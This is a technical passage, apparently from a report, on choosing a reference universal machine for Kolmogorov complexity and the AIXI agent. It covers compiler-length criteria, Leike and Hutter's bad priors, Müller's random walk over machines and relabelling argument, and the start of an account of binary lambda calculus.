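The formal version compares one machine with another. $K_U(V)$ is the number of extra bits that $U$ needs in order to run the programs of $V$. Suppose we trust $U$ and want to judge $V$. Rearranging the invariance theorem gives

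$$K_V(x) \ge K_U(x) - K_U(V) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

If $U$ can run the programs of $V$ with a 200-bit compiler, then no string is more than 200 bits simpler on $V$ than on $U$. Requiring a short compiler therefore excludes $U_{\text{bad}}$, whose compiler is about a million bits long. Leike and Hutter trace this requirement to Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI.

The inequality stops $V$ from making complicated things look simple, but $V$ can make simple things look complicated, as the indifference machine does. For a lifetime of a million steps, that machine has no program of a million bits or fewer. It still satisfies the inequality, because its compiler on $U$ needs only the number 1,000,000, which takes a few dozen bits at most, and some code to apply the mask.

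Leike and Hutter therefore also consider the reverse demand, that $V$ should be able to run the programs of $U$ with a short compiler. This demand alone would not exclude $U_{\text{bad}}$, since one bit is enough to make $U_{\text{bad}}$ behave like $U_{\text{nice}}$. The two demands together are much stronger. If both compilers have at most $c$ bits, the complexity of every string differs by at most $c$ bits between the two machines. The indifference machine with a long lifetime fails to meet both demands. If $U$ has a program of $k$ bits, the compiler and that program must together exceed $m$ bits, so the compiler alone must have more than $m-k$ bits.

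Rathmanner and Hutter state a bolder claim, the short compiler assumption, which they also credit to the 2005 book. Under this assumption, for any two natural Turing-equivalent formal systems, a single short program on one can interpret every program of the other. One direction of the link between naturalness and short compilers is provable, because by the inequality above a short compiler rules out a large bias towards complicated strings. The converse, that machines without such a bias always have short compilers for each other, is an assumption. They also point out that "short" has to be defined, and that a higher limit on length admits more machines.

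The two-way demand can also rule out a harmless machine. For example, a machine $V$ could ignore every program that does not begin with a million zeros, and after those zeros run the rest as $U$ would. The compiler for $U$ on $V$ has a million bits, so $V$ fails the demand. But every output is less likely on $V$ than on $U$ by the same factor, $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, which cancels when AIXI compares actions, so AIXI would take the same actions on both machines.

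### Compiler lengths of the bad machines

Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the compiler lengths of their own two machines. The last row adds $U_{\text{bad}}$ for comparison.

| Machine $V$ | Bits to run $V$ on an ordinary machine $U$ | Bits to run $U$ on $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime $m$ | $K(U) + K(m) + O(1)$ | $m$ |
| Dogmatic, policy $\pi$, threshold $\varepsilon$ | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon) + O(1)$ | $\lceil -\log_2 \varepsilon \rceil$ |
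| $U_{\text{bad}}$ | about 1,000,000 | 1 |

Here $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for $U$ on $U$ itself, and $O(1)$ is a fixed amount of connecting code. The brackets around the logarithm mean rounding up.

The dogmatic machine for the policy "do nothing" with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ passes the two-way test because both compilers are short. The policy and the number are easy to describe, so the first compiler consists of little more than $U$ and a few lines of code that check the agent's action and cut off its reward. The second compiler is 7 bits long, since $-\log_2 0.01 \approx 6.64$.

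The table's figure of 7 bits differs slightly from the proof in the same paper, which gives the ordinary mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2 = 0.005$ inside the dogmatic one. Since $-\log_2 0.005 \approx 7.64$, that weight requires 8 bits. But the proof leaves almost half of the total weight unused, and only the ratio between the two parts affects the agent. A machine that uses all the weight needs just 7 bits. It first reads seven bits. If they are all 0, it runs the rest of the program as $U$ would. Otherwise it does the same until the agent first disobeys $\pi$, then prints zero rewards for ever. The all-zero case has a weight of 1/128, so disobedience is worth at most 0.0078, which is below the threshold of 0.01. The table's figure is therefore achievable, and the proof's extra bit doesn't affect the argument.

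Strengthening the threat takes only a few more bits. Each additional bit halves the expected reward below which the agent is willing to deviate from $\pi$, so with 20 bits AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than about a millionth of the maximum reward from doing so. Even a very strict limit on the number of bits would not help much. A one-bit prefix puts the threshold at one half, so an agent that expects a reward of 0.51 from doing nothing will keep doing nothing even if another action would yield 1.

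An interpreter for a real programming language usually runs to thousands of lines. Any allowance large enough to count two such languages as close will also count the dogmatic machine for "do nothing" as close to either of them. The criterion ranks the dogmatic machine as much nearer to $U$ than most real programming languages are. It also admits the indifference machine for short lifetimes, since a lifetime of 100 steps requires a mask of only 100 bits.

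The criterion does exclude some dogmatic machines. If $\pi$ is a table of a million arbitrary actions, for example, the compiler has to contain the table. But a simple policy is enough to ruin an agent. The inequality limits how many bits shorter a machine can make a hypothesis's description, and for a simple policy "obey or lose everything" already has a short description on $U$. Shortening it by a few hundred bits can raise the hypothesis's weight from negligible to 99 per cent.

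### A short description of the machine

We could instead judge a machine by its own size, for example by the number of states of a Turing machine or the length of a language's specification. This again excludes $U_{\text{bad}}$, whose specification contains a million random bits. It still allows the indifference machine and the dogmatic machine for a simple policy, since each adds only a few lines to the specification of an ordinary machine. If we write the specification as a program for $U$, its length is in effect $K_U(V)$, and the test is the same as the one-way compiler criterion.

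A machine can have a short interpreter for its own language even when it has a lot of data built in. Preferring machines with short self-descriptions is therefore not a reliable way to avoid this dependence on $U$. Suppose a language offers the million random bits of $s$ as a constant that any program can use. An interpreter for this language, written in the language itself, can use the constant too, so it can be short without spelling out $s$.

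Leike's Gödel machine gives the same output as an ordinary machine on every input, although its description includes a search for a contradiction in arithmetic. The compiler from either machine to the other is the empty string, so no criterion based on program length can distinguish them. Only a rule about the machines' descriptions could, but a rule favoring short descriptions might not exclude the Gödel machine, because the search also has a short description.

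Rathmanner and Hutter observe that a machine's internal construction does not matter for most purposes, because complexity depends only on which output the machine gives for each input. Choosing a universal machine therefore amounts to choosing a scheme for encoding other machines as strings. They find it easier to argue for a natural encoding than for a natural machine, but concede that the core problem remains.

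### Programs that produce output

On some machines nearly every random program gets stuck before it prints anything. One might prefer a language in which most programs do something. For machines whose programs halt, the relevant number is the halting probability

$$\Omega_U = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ halts}} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

the chance that a program made of coin tosses eventually stops with an output. For a monotone machine the corresponding number is the chance that it prints at least one symbol.

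Every universal machine has some programs that eventually stop printing. If all its programs printed for ever, $M_U(x0) + M_U(x1)$ would always equal $M_U(x)$. Running more programs for longer gives rising lower bounds on each of these numbers, and because they would add up exactly, a lower bound on $M_U(x0)$ would give an upper bound on $M_U(x1)$, and vice versa. $M_U$ would then be computable. But any computable predictor fails on the sequence in which each bit is the one it gave the lower probability. That sequence is computable, so a universal predictor must succeed on it. The criterion can therefore only require that few programs stop printing.

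It is a poor test. It rejects the machine that requires every program to start with a million zeros, although that machine is harmless. The indifference machine has the same share of productive programs as the ordinary machine it comes from, because every mask is acceptable. $U_{\text{bad}}$ scores higher than $U_{\text{nice}}$, the machine it comes from. Half of its programs, by weight, print $s$ and halt, so its halting probability is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\Omega$, where $\Omega$ is the halting probability of $U_{\text{nice}}$. Anyone can push the share towards 1 in the same way, by making short programs print something useless and halt.

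### What an agent needs beyond a predictor

All of these criteria come from the theory of strings. An agent's machine must also exchange actions and percepts in time order. Ordinary programming languages do not enforce this order, so they need a wrapper that holds back each action until the program has printed the previous percept. Leike and Hutter's bad machines already meet this requirement.

The machine must also represent environments that involve chance. On a monotone machine, a program can use the unread part of its input as a supply of coin tosses. If the instruction "copy the rest of the input" takes 10 bits, then exactly one program of $10 + n$ bits that begins with it produces any given string of $n$ tosses, and together these programs represent a fair coin with weight $2^{-10}$. A machine that had to read its whole program before printing could not do this for an environment that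 never ends.

Fixing the machine still leaves a choice between the mixture built from coin tosses and the one with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$. The constant factor between them matters little for forecasting, but it could change which of two actions AIXI prefers. Anyone proposing a reference machine should therefore specify which mixture they mean.

Another difficulty is that if high rewards are easier to program than low ones, AIXI will start out expecting high rewards. Leike and Hutter mention a "symmetric" universal prior due to Shane Legg and Joel Veness, under which an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. One way to get such a prior is to have the machine read an extra bit at the start and, if that bit is 1, replace every reward $r$ with $1-r$. Each environment is then paired with another of equal weight whose rewards are reversed. An agent that ignores its percepts scores $V$ in one and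 $1-V$ in the other, so it averages 1/2, provided that every program keeps producing percepts.

Symmetry removes the rigged intelligence test in which a first move to the left meant reward 0 forever, because the same move gives reward 1 forever in the twin environment. It also weakens the dogmatic threat, because every environment that punishes disobedience has a twin that rewards it. But experience can break this balance. Suppose the threatening environment always gives reward 1 at the first step and then starts to enforce $\pi$, so its twin always gives 0 at the first step. An agent whose first reward is 1 can rule out the twin, and from then on nothing offsets the threat.

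In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) had already shown that the Legg-Hutter score is unbiased only if the universal machine is restricted. He also adapted the score to finite state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory, and proved a No Free Lunch result for that version. Such results show that every method does equally well on average when all problems count equally. An agent therefore needs some bias, and a reference machine can be too neutral. The indifference machine, for example, is perfectly neutral between actions, so AIXI learns nothing useful when using it.

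The criterion most relevant to the dogmatic prior is that the weights should not penalise actions merely because the agent has never tried them. A machine can violate this without any explicit threat. Suppose half of all programs, by weight, stop producing output the first time the agent takes action 1. Leike and Hutter say the missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies. The value formula counts it as zero reward, so until the agent has taken action 1 once, the action's estimated value is half what it would otherwise be. The dogmatic machine is a more extreme case.

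Leike and Hutter do not turn this into a formal condition. One version would require that, after any history, the environments in which an untried action leads to lasting ruin have at most a fixed multiple of the weight of those in which it leads to lasting success. This would exclude the dogmatic machine and its symmetric variant, but it would also exclude sensible caution. Someone who has seen others die of a poison should give far more weight to ruin than to success, even though he has never tasted it. His inference from their case to his own also depends on the prior, so it is hard to forbid unreasonable fears of untried actions while permitting reasonable ones.

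### Combining several properties

Since each criterion lets something through, one might impose several at once. Hutter proposed this in 2009. He wanted to identify a class of natural machines in order to pin down the unknown constants in the theorems of algorithmic information theory. As a moderate first step he suggested defining a class $C_i$ of universal machines, or of universal priors, for each desirable property $P_i$, and then proving that some machine belongs to all of the classes:

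$$\bigcap_i C_i \neq \emptyset.$$

He did not say which properties these should be. He noted that a few results in the field hold only for particular universal machines, so some properties do distinguish universal machines from one another.

The next problem on Hutter's list comes closest to supplying a candidate. A universal prior's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one, but they can still fail to converge on a set of sequences that has probability zero. A stricter standard requires convergence on every Martin-Löf random sequence, meaning every sequence that passes all computable tests of randomness. Some universal priors fail this standard. Hutter wrote that others might meet it, and that these would probably have interesting additional structure. He did not propose the standard as a definition of naturalness, and it applies only to prediction.

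Showing that the classes intersect would prove that the properties are compatible, but not that the machines in the intersection are good. For agents, the mixing result gives a simple check on any proposed property. It says that a universal mixture remains universal after a large weight is added to any chosen environment. A property that still holds after this change cannot exclude the dogmatic prior. The property of having short compilers in both directions still holds whenever the chosen environment is simple.

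### The regress, and the reply to it

The compiler criterion has another weakness, which would remain even if it excluded every bad machine. A compiler is a program, and we have to measure its length on some machine. Leike and Hutter say that the criterion therefore only replaces the choice of a reference machine with the choice of a machine for measuring compilers. Rathmanner and Hutter make the same point about their own definition, which relies on a universally agreed reference machine. There was no such agreement in 2011, and they say it is circular to try to settle the matter by picking the most natural machine.

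Measuring in both directions doesn't remove the regress, because a two-way test can show that two machines are far apart but not which one is odd. Someone who starts from the language with $s$ built in and runs the test from there will find that this language passes and $U_{\text{nice}}$ fails, because $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs a million bits to run programs that use $s$. Similarly, "green" seems odd to a speaker who starts from "grue" and "bleen".

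No machine would meet a requirement that every other universal machine can emulate it with a short compiler. For any $U$ and any $n$, there is a universal machine that produces output only for programs that begin with a particular $n$-bit string, so a compiler for $U$ on that machine needs at least about $n$ bits.

The best reply is that we do not need a single winner. Rathmanner and Hutter report an argument from the 2005 book that the exact choice is unimportant as long as the machine is intuitively natural, because by the short compiler assumption all such machines give nearly the same complexities. On this view it is more useful to have some fixed point of reference than to have the best one. Compiler lengths also behave like distances, since we can run one compiler inside another:

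$$K_U(W) \le K_U(V) + K_V(W).$$

If every member of a family is within 200 bits of some central machine in both directions, then any two members are within 400 bits of each other. A theorem proved for one member would then hold for all of them with a known constant. The languages people have designed might form such a family.

This is a good answer for prediction over long sequences, but it does not determine which family of machines to use. The machines with $s$ built in are also close to one another, and so are the machines near any other eccentric choice. Preferring the family that contains our own languages is reasonable, but it relies on the same intuition about naturalness that the criterion was meant to replace.

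For an agent the reply fails more seriously, because machines in the same family can lead to opposite actions. The dogmatic machines for "always press left" and "always press right" are both close to $U$, so by the inequality above they are close to each other. AIXI presses left on one and right on the other, for as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. A family of close machines would have been enough if AIXI were essentially independent of the universal machine, as Hutter still expected in 2009, though he said that nobody had proved it. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI does not have this independence.

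Whether a blind pick from the family is likely to yield a dogmatic machine depends on the probability distribution over machines, and somebody would have to choose that distribution. Müller tried to derive one from the machines themselves by letting them emulate one another at random.

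## Ranking machines by how easily they emulate one another

One extra bit makes $U_{\text{bad}}$ run as $U_{\text{nice}}$, but $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs about a million bits to run as $U_{\text{bad}}$. Müller hoped that this was a general pattern and that unnatural machines are hard to emulate. In a paper that circulated from 2006 and appeared in a journal in 2010, he tried to turn the pattern into a probability distribution $\mu$ over all universal machines. Nobody would then have to pick a reference machine, because the probability of a string $s$ would be an average over all of them:

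$$P(s) = \sum_{U \text{ universal}} \mu(U)\, P_U(s).$$

Here $P_U(s)$ is the probability that $U$ prints $s$ and halts when coin tosses supply its program. The quantity $-\log_2 P(s)$ would be a Kolmogorov complexity that does not depend on any one machine.

### A random walk over machines

In Müller's setting a machine takes a finite string as input and either halts with an output string or runs for ever. Machine $C$ emulates machine $D$ through the prefix $x$ if

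$$C(xy) = D(y) \quad \text{for every string } y.$$

The prefix can be as short as one bit. Feeding a bit to a machine turns it into another machine, which treats its input as the first machine would treat whatever followed that bit. Feeding 1 to $U_{\text{bad}}$ gives $U_{\text{nice}}$. Feeding 0 to $U_{\text{bad}}$ gives a machine that is not universal, because it prints $s$ if it gets no more input and otherwise prints nothing.

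For any universal machine, at least one of the two possible input bits turns it into another universal machine. This is because a universal machine $U$ can emulate some other universal machine after reading a prefix of at least one bit, and after the first bit of that prefix it can still do so by reading the rest. Müller therefore defines a random walk that starts at any universal machine. At each step, a coin toss determines the bit fed to the machine, and the walk moves to the machine that results. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. From $U_{\text{bad}}$ the walk goes to $U_{\text{nice}}$ with certainty, but it returns only if the coin tosses happen to produce a description of $U_{\text{bad}}$, including all of $s$.

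A model with two machines shows what this could achieve. Suppose $A$ always turns into $B$, while $B$ turns into $A$ once in a thousand steps and otherwise stays as it is. In the long run the walk spends one step in 1,001 at $A$, so $A$ gets a weight of about 0.001. With more machines, the weights have to satisfy

$$\mu(U) = \sum_{V} \mu(V)\, P_V(U),$$

where $P_V(U)$ is the probability that one step leads from $V$ to $U$. A distribution with this property is stationary, because a further step of the walk leaves it unchanged. Google's PageRank works in a similar way, giving a web page a high rank if highly ranked pages link to it.

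The walk can get from any universal machine to any other, since each can emulate all the rest. It doesn't run in a fixed cycle, because some universal machines can turn into themselves. A standard theorem on Markov chains (random processes in which the next step depends only on the present state) then leaves two possibilities. In the first, the walk has a positive long-run probability of being at each machine, and these probabilities add up to 1 and don't depend on the starting machine. Such a walk is called positive recurrent, and the average time between its visits to any machine is finite. In the second, the long-run probability is zero for every machine. Müller needed the walk to be positive recurrent.

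Even a positive recurrent walk might not have ranked the machines as he wanted. He proves that its weights would obey

$$2^{-K_C(D)} \;\le\; \frac{\mu(D)}{\mu(C)} \;\le\; 2^{K_D(C)}.$$

If two machines have ten-bit compilers for each other, their weights differ by a factor of at most 1,024. For $C = U_{\text{bad}}$ and $D = U_{\text{nice}}$, the inequality puts the weight of $U_{\text{nice}}$ between half and about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ times that of $U_{\text{bad}}$, which allows an enormous preference for $U_{\text{nice}}$ but does not guarantee one.

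### Why the walk never settles down

The walk over all universal machines is not positive recurrent. Müller proves this with a machine $M_1$ that cuts its input into successive blocks of 1, 2, 3, ... bits. After the first block that contains only zeros, it runs a universal machine $U$ on the rest of the input. If there is no such block, it prints a 1 for every complete block. For example, it splits 1010001101 into 1, 01, 000 and a remainder 1101, and because the third block is all zeros, it outputs $U(1101)$. Given 101100, it prints 111 because none of the blocks 1, 01 and 100 is all zeros.

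Let $M_2$ be the machine that $M_1$ becomes after reading a 1. $M_2$ reads a block of two bits and becomes $U$ if they are 00. The blocks 01, 10 and 11 have the same effect on the rest of the computation, so each turns $M_2$ into the same machine, $M_3$. In general, $M_i$ reads a block of $i$ bits, becomes $U$ if they are all zeros, and otherwise becomes $M_{i+1}$. Every $M_i$ is universal because $i$ zeros make it run $U$. The machines are all different because $M_i$ prints $i-1$ ones when given no input.

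A block of $i$ coin tosses is all zeros with probability $2^{-i}$, so the walk passes from $M_i$ to $M_{i+1}$ with probability $1 - 2^{-i}$. The probability that it moves along the sequence for ever is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} (1 - 2^{-i}) = \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac78 \cdots = 0.2887\ldots$$

A walk that starts at $M_1$ has at least this probability, about 29 per cent, of never returning, since the machines it passes through mid-block also differ from $M_1$. Because the walk can reach $M_1$ from anywhere, it visits every machine only finitely often. Its long-run probability of being at each machine is therefore zero, and no stationary distribution exists.

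Müller compares $M_1$ to a computer virus, because it emulates many slightly modified copies of itself, and names the theorem after Markoff Chaney, a character in Robert Anton Wilson's *Illuminatus!* novels. The construction also shows a flaw in the original idea, which is that some unnatural machines are easy to emulate. $M_{1000}$ is awkward because it needs a thousand zeros before it runs an ordinary program, but $M_{999}$ turns into it almost every time, and $U$ can emulate it with a short compiler that describes $M_1$ and the number 1,000.

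### Smaller sets of machines

The walk does settle down on some smaller sets of machines. Müller builds one such set by giving every machine a reset code. The construction starts with a string $u$ of at least two bits and a universal machine $U$ that can emulate every other machine through a prefix that doesn't contain $u$. Müller then modifies each machine so that it behaves as before until $u$ appears in its input. After that, it treats the remaining input as $U$ would, except that $u$ still works as the reset code. Let $V$ be the modified version of $U$.

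From any machine, the next tosses spell $u$ with a probability of at least $2^{-|u|}$, where $|u|$ is the length of $u$, and this takes the walk to $V$. If $u$ has ten bits, the walk returns to $V$ at least once every 1,024 steps on average. It can no longer drift away from $V$ forever, and $V$ has a stationary weight of at least 1/1,024. PageRank uses the same device when its imaginary reader occasionally jumps to another page instead of following a link.

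The resulting distribution has some of the properties Müller wanted. It doesn't depend on where the walk starts, and it gives every string a probability, which is the chance that the machine the walk has reached prints that string if the input stops there. Under further conditions on the set of machines, this probability equals the average over machines that he set out to define. A single machine might favour 10111 over 01000, but the two strings get equal probability if the set contains, for each machine, another that prints the same output with every bit flipped. The probabilities are not computable in general.

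The recipe requires a choice of $u$ and $U$, and the choice of $U$ matters a great deal. Suppose $u$ is nine zeros followed by a one and $U$ is a version of $U_{\text{bad}}$, which the recipe allows. The walk then spends at least 1/1,024 of its time at $V$, and half the time the next toss is 0, which takes it to a machine that prints $s$ without further input. So the million random bits of $s$ have a probability of at least 1/2,048. The reset therefore reintroduces the bias of $U_{\text{bad}}$ that the average was supposed to remove.

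### Relabelling the outputs

Perhaps one of these smaller sets is the natural one. Müller's second argument is directed against this hope, and it has four premises.

1. A relabelling is a computable permutation $\sigma$ of the finite strings. For every machine $C$ there is a relabelled machine $\sigma \circ C$, which runs $C$ and prints $\sigma(z)$ where $C$ would have printed $z$.
2. Relabelling preserves emulation. If $C(xy) = D(y)$ for every $y$, then $\sigma(C(xy)) = \sigma(D(y))$ for every $y$, so $\sigma \circ C$ emulates $\sigma \circ D$ through the same prefix $x$.
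3. The walk depends only on which prefix turns which machine into which. If we relabel every machine in a set, the walk on the new set has the same transition probabilities and the same stationary weights.
4. No labelling of the outputs is the correct one.

Premise 1 is a definition, and premises 2 and 3 are short theorems. Together they give another proof that the full set of universal machines has no stationary distribution. That set contains every relabelled version of its members, so a string $z$ and its relabelled version $\sigma(z)$ would need the same probability. Relabellings can turn $z$ into infinitely many other strings. Infinitely many equal probabilities can add up to 1 or less only if they are all zero, so every string would have probability zero.

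The same premises show that no set is the only one with a stationary distribution. If a set $\Phi$ has one, so does the relabelled set $\sigma \circ \Phi$, and the two sets differ for some $\sigma$. Müller concludes that $\sigma \circ \Phi$ is as good a candidate as $\Phi$ for the most natural set. This step needs premise 4, because a set could share all its emulation relations with another and still be less natural for some other reason.

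An example shows how little emulation reveals. Let $\sigma$ exchange the random string $s$ with a string of a million zeros and leave all other strings alone. On $\sigma \circ U_{\text{nice}}$, a short loop prints $s$, and the million zeros have no short program. This machine is as strange as $U_{\text{bad}}$. But $U_{\text{bad}}$ gave itself away because its compilers had such unequal lengths, and here they are exactly equal:

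$$K_{U}(\sigma \circ U) = K_{\sigma \circ U}(\sigma \circ \sigma \circ U) = K_{\sigma \circ U}(U), \qquad U = U_{\text{nice}}.$$

The first equality holds because relabelling both machines does not change the length of the compiler, and the second because swapping two strings twice restores the original order. Each machine needs about a million bits to emulate the other, so we cannot use the comparison to decide which is the natural one.

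### The gas example, and how far the argument reaches

Müller defends premise 4 with an example from physics. To measure the complexity of a gas's microstate (the positions and velocities of all its particles, rounded so that there are only countably many possibilities), we first have to write the microstate as a string. One person might list the positions before the velocities, while another reverses the order or uses a different number format. If both encodings are computable and lossless, a computable permutation $\sigma$ turns one into the other. The first person assigns the microstate $m$ the complexity $K(e(m))$, where $e$ is the first encoding, and the second assigns it $K(\sigma(e(m)))$. Even a perfect measure of complexity for strings would not remove this ambiguity. Müller adds that a similar choice arises when we decide how to read the output from a Turing machine's tape.

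From this he concludes that nobody can remove the additive constants from Kolmogorov complexity. In the abstract he writes that the result suggests this, but in the discussion he presents it as the paper's second main result, and his final sentence reads "we think that all those attempts must fail". He does not prove a theorem about every possible attempt, which would require a definition of what counts as an attempt.

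Much of the claim can be proved, however, from premises 1 and 2 alone. Any rule that assigns probabilities to universal machines based only on their emulation relations, whether or not it uses a random walk, must give a machine and all its relabelled versions the same probability. There are infinitely many such versions, so that probability must be zero, and no rule of this kind can work.

A rule can fall outside this proof by using other information, such as the number of states in a Turing machine or the length of a machine's description in a particular language. Müller's only argument against these rules is the one from encodings, which shows that they all involve a convention, but not that they are all equally arbitrary. Changing the order of positions and velocities takes a short program, so it changes the complexity of any microstate by very little. The relabelling that exchanges $s$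 with a million zeros takes a program of about a million bits. We could therefore allow only simple relabellings and accept a small remaining ambiguity, but which relabellings count as simple again depends on the machine used to measure them.

### Agents with a fixed interface

Müller's machines halt and print a string, while AIXI needs a monotone machine that exchanges actions and percepts. He does not cover that case in the 2010 paper, so this report's arguments about agents extend his work.

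The proof with $M_1$ needs a small change. $M_1$ now prints nothing until it has found a block of zeros, and then runs a universal monotone machine on the rest of its input. In the agent setting, the machine can read these blocks before it reads the first action. Each $M_i$ still passes to the next with probability $1 - 2^{-i}$, so the walk over these machines may also never return to where it started.

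The relabelling argument is more delicate for monotone machines, because they print their output one symbol at a time and a relabelling has to respect that order. *Law without law* (Müller, 2017), a paper on the foundations of physics, defines the permitted relabellings for such machines. They keep the length of every string, and if one string begins with another, the same is true of their relabelled versions. One example is reversing every bit. Another exchanges $s$ with a million zeros by reversing each bit at which they differ, but this also changes every other string. A string of $n$ bits has at most $2^n$ relabelled versions, so the earlier proof, which needed infinitely many versions of a single string, no longer works.

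We can repair the argument by counting machines instead of strings. For each $k$, take the machine that does what $U$ does but flips the $k$-th bit of the output. These machines are all different but have the same emulation relations, so a rule based on emulation must give infinitely many of them the same weight, which can only be zero.

Reversing the agent's $k$-th action before the machine reads it also preserves emulation. If, despite the proof, some rule based on emulation did provide weights for these machines, then for every machine there would be another of equal weight on which the $k$-th action has the opposite effect. If we averaged the universal priors with these weights, the probability of any sequence of percepts would not depend on the actions. The average would therefore be an indifference prior, under which every policy is optimal, so an agent could not use a completely neutral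 weighting of machines even if one existed.

If a robot's interface is fixed, its designer has a reason to reject machines that reverse actions or rewards. Action 1 closes the gripper, and a reward of 1 is better than a reward of 0, whatever anyone calls them. This is also a good answer to the gas example, which depends on our freedom to choose an encoding. But the reason has to come from what the actions and rewards mean. The random walk cannot supply it, because compiler lengths are the same with and without the reversal. A fixed interface also does not settle everything about the observations, since one robot's camera may send its image row by row and another's column by column.

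### Replies and later attempts

Leike and Hutter call the proposal a "remarkable but unsuccessful attempt" to find natural machines. They attribute the failure to the missing stationary distribution and do not discuss the relabelling argument. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) still proposes the paper for a seminar, under theoretical and foundational work. A brief search found no published rebuttal, but one may exist.

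*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) has the more modest aim of finding a definition that is "independent enough" of the additive constants. It offers tools for checking whether different models of computation give strings the same relative complexities. Müller's theorems do not rule this out, since anyone can test whether ordinary models agree. But the relabelled versions of these models agree with one another just as well about a different set of strings, so agreement alone does not show which family is the natural one.

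Müller himself stopped looking for a preferred machine. *Law without law* proposes that universal induction determines the chances of what an observer will see next, which raises the question of which machine's universal prior to use. Müller answers that, in principle, there is no correct machine and no right way to average over all of them, and he connects this with Goodman's riddle about "grue". His theory therefore allows any universal machine and counts only statements that hold for all of them as its predictions.

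Relabelling does no harm on this approach, because a relabelled universal machine is still universal. Relabelling changes each prior but not the set of all universal priors. Müller's theory predicts only what an infinite set of probability distributions have in common. He compares this shift to the one from Newtonian mechanics, which predicts outcomes, to quantum theory, which predicts their probabilities. He also requires that anyone who picks a machine keep it. Otherwise a person could switch machines after every observation and justify almost any forecast for the next one.

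Some substantial statements survive this restriction. Müller proves one about any property that a program can check, such as that at least 90 per cent of the bits so far are ones. If the property has held at every step and can always continue to hold, then under every universal prior the probability that it holds at the next step approaches 1, and the probabilities of its first failure at each later step add up to a finite number. The speed of convergence depends on the machine. In a dialogue in the paper, a sceptical physicist asks how likely a regularity is to continue after $n$ observations, and the defender of the theory cannot give a number.

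Müller (2024) keeps the same rule in *Algorithmic idealism*, a less technical account of the theory, and McQueen and Müller (2026) keep it too. They compare it to perturbation theory in physics, where a calculation is valid if some parameter is "small", although nobody defines exactly how small. Their predictions likewise concern observers whose states contain a lot of information, with no exact threshold.

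The rule is easy to break. McQueen and Müller discuss a patient whose two brain hemispheres end up in different bodies. McQueen, who argues against the theory, interprets it as giving the patient about a 0.5 chance of continuing as either one, because the two futures are about equally compressible. But Müller had noted in 2017 that, for a single step from a given state, a suitable choice of machine can produce practically any probability between zero and one, so 0.5 is not a prediction by the theory's own standard.

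A theory of physics may not need such numbers, but AIXI cannot choose an action without them. Someone therefore still has to pick a reference machine, and one place to look is among the small formal languages that logicians designed to describe computation.

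## Lambda calculus, combinators and Lisp as reference machines

Alonzo Church published the lambda calculus in 1932, about thirty years before Solomonoff measured simplicity by program length, so he cannot have designed it to make particular strings simple. Its definition takes only a few lines, and the definition of combinatory logic, a close relative, is even shorter. The programming language Lisp grew from similar ideas. John Tromp and Gregory Chaitin turned these systems into exact reference machines to replace the unknown constants of algorithmic information theory with numbers.

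### Computing with functions alone

A lambda term has one of three forms. It can be a variable such as $x$, a function $\lambda x.M$ that takes an input $x$ and returns the term $M$, or an application $M\,N$, which applies $M$ to $N$. The language has no numbers, strings or loops. Its only computation step takes a function applied to an argument and puts the argument in place of the variable:

$$(\lambda x.M)\,N \;\to\; M[x := N].$$

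For example, $(\lambda x.\,x\,x)(\lambda y.\,y)$ becomes $(\lambda y.\,y)(\lambda y.\,y)$ and then $\lambda y.\,y$. The last term contains no function applied to an argument, so the computation stops. Such a term is in normal form and counts as the output.

Everything else is built from functions. The term $\text{true} = \lambda x.\lambda y.\,x$ returns the first of two arguments and $\text{false} = \lambda x.\lambda y.\,y$ returns the second, so for a truth value $b$, $b\,M\,N$ means "if $b$ then $M$, otherwise $N$". The pair $\langle M, N\rangle = \lambda z.\,z\,M\,N$ returns $M$ when applied to true and $N$ when applied to false. Lists are nested pairs.

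Lambda calculus expresses repetition by applying a function to itself. The term $\Omega = (\lambda x.\,x\,x)(\lambda x.\,x\,x)$ turns into itself at every step, so it never stops. A small variation gives a function access to its own definition, so that it can call itself. With these tools lambda calculus can simulate any Turing machine. Two lists hold the tape to the left and right of the machine's head, and a function that calls itself carries out the machine's steps.

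### Turning terms into bits

To measure length in bits we need a binary code for terms. Tromp invented one in 2004 and named it binary lambda calculus. It first replaces the names of variables with numbers. The number 1 stands for the variable of the nearest enclosing $\lambda$, 2 for the next one out, and so on, so $\lambda x.\lambda y.\,x$ becomes $\lambda\lambda\,2$. It then writes a function as 00 followed by the code for its body, an application as 01 followed by the codes for its two parts, and variable $i$ as $i$ ones followed by a zero.

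| Term | With numbers | Code | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| identity, $\lambda x.\,x$ | $\lambda\,1$ | 00 10 | 4 |
| false | $\lambda\lambda\,1$ | 00 00 10 | 6 |
| true | $\lambda\lambda\,2$ | 00 00 110 | 7 |
| two, $\lambda f.\lambda x.\,f(f\,x)$ | $\lambda\lambda\,2\,(2\,1)$ | 00 00 01 110 01 110 10 | 16 |

The last row is the number 2, written in the usual way as a function that applies $f$ twice. The code begins with two function markers (00 00), followed by an application (01) of $f$ (110) to a second application (01), which applies $f$ (110) to $x$ (10).

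The spaces in the table are only for readability. One term must follow 00, two must follow 01, and a variable ends at its zero, so a machine can always detect the end of a term. The code is therefore prefix-free, which is necessary for converting lengths to probabilities.

### Input, output and the universal machine

Lambda calculus has no built-in way to read data. In *Binary Lambda Calculus*, Tromp represents the bit 0 by true, the bit 1 by false, and a string by nested pairs, so that 011 becomes $\langle \text{true}, \langle \text{false}, \langle \text{false}, z\rangle\rangle\rangle$. The final $z$ can be a recognisable end marker, for which he uses false. If $z$ is $\Omega$ instead, a program that tries to read past the last bit never halts, so it has to determine where its input ends without a marker, as prefix-free programs do.

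The universal machine is itself a lambda term, $U$. It reads the code $\hat{M}$ of a term $M$ from the front of its input and applies $M$ to the rest:

$$U(\hat{M} : N) = M\,N.$$

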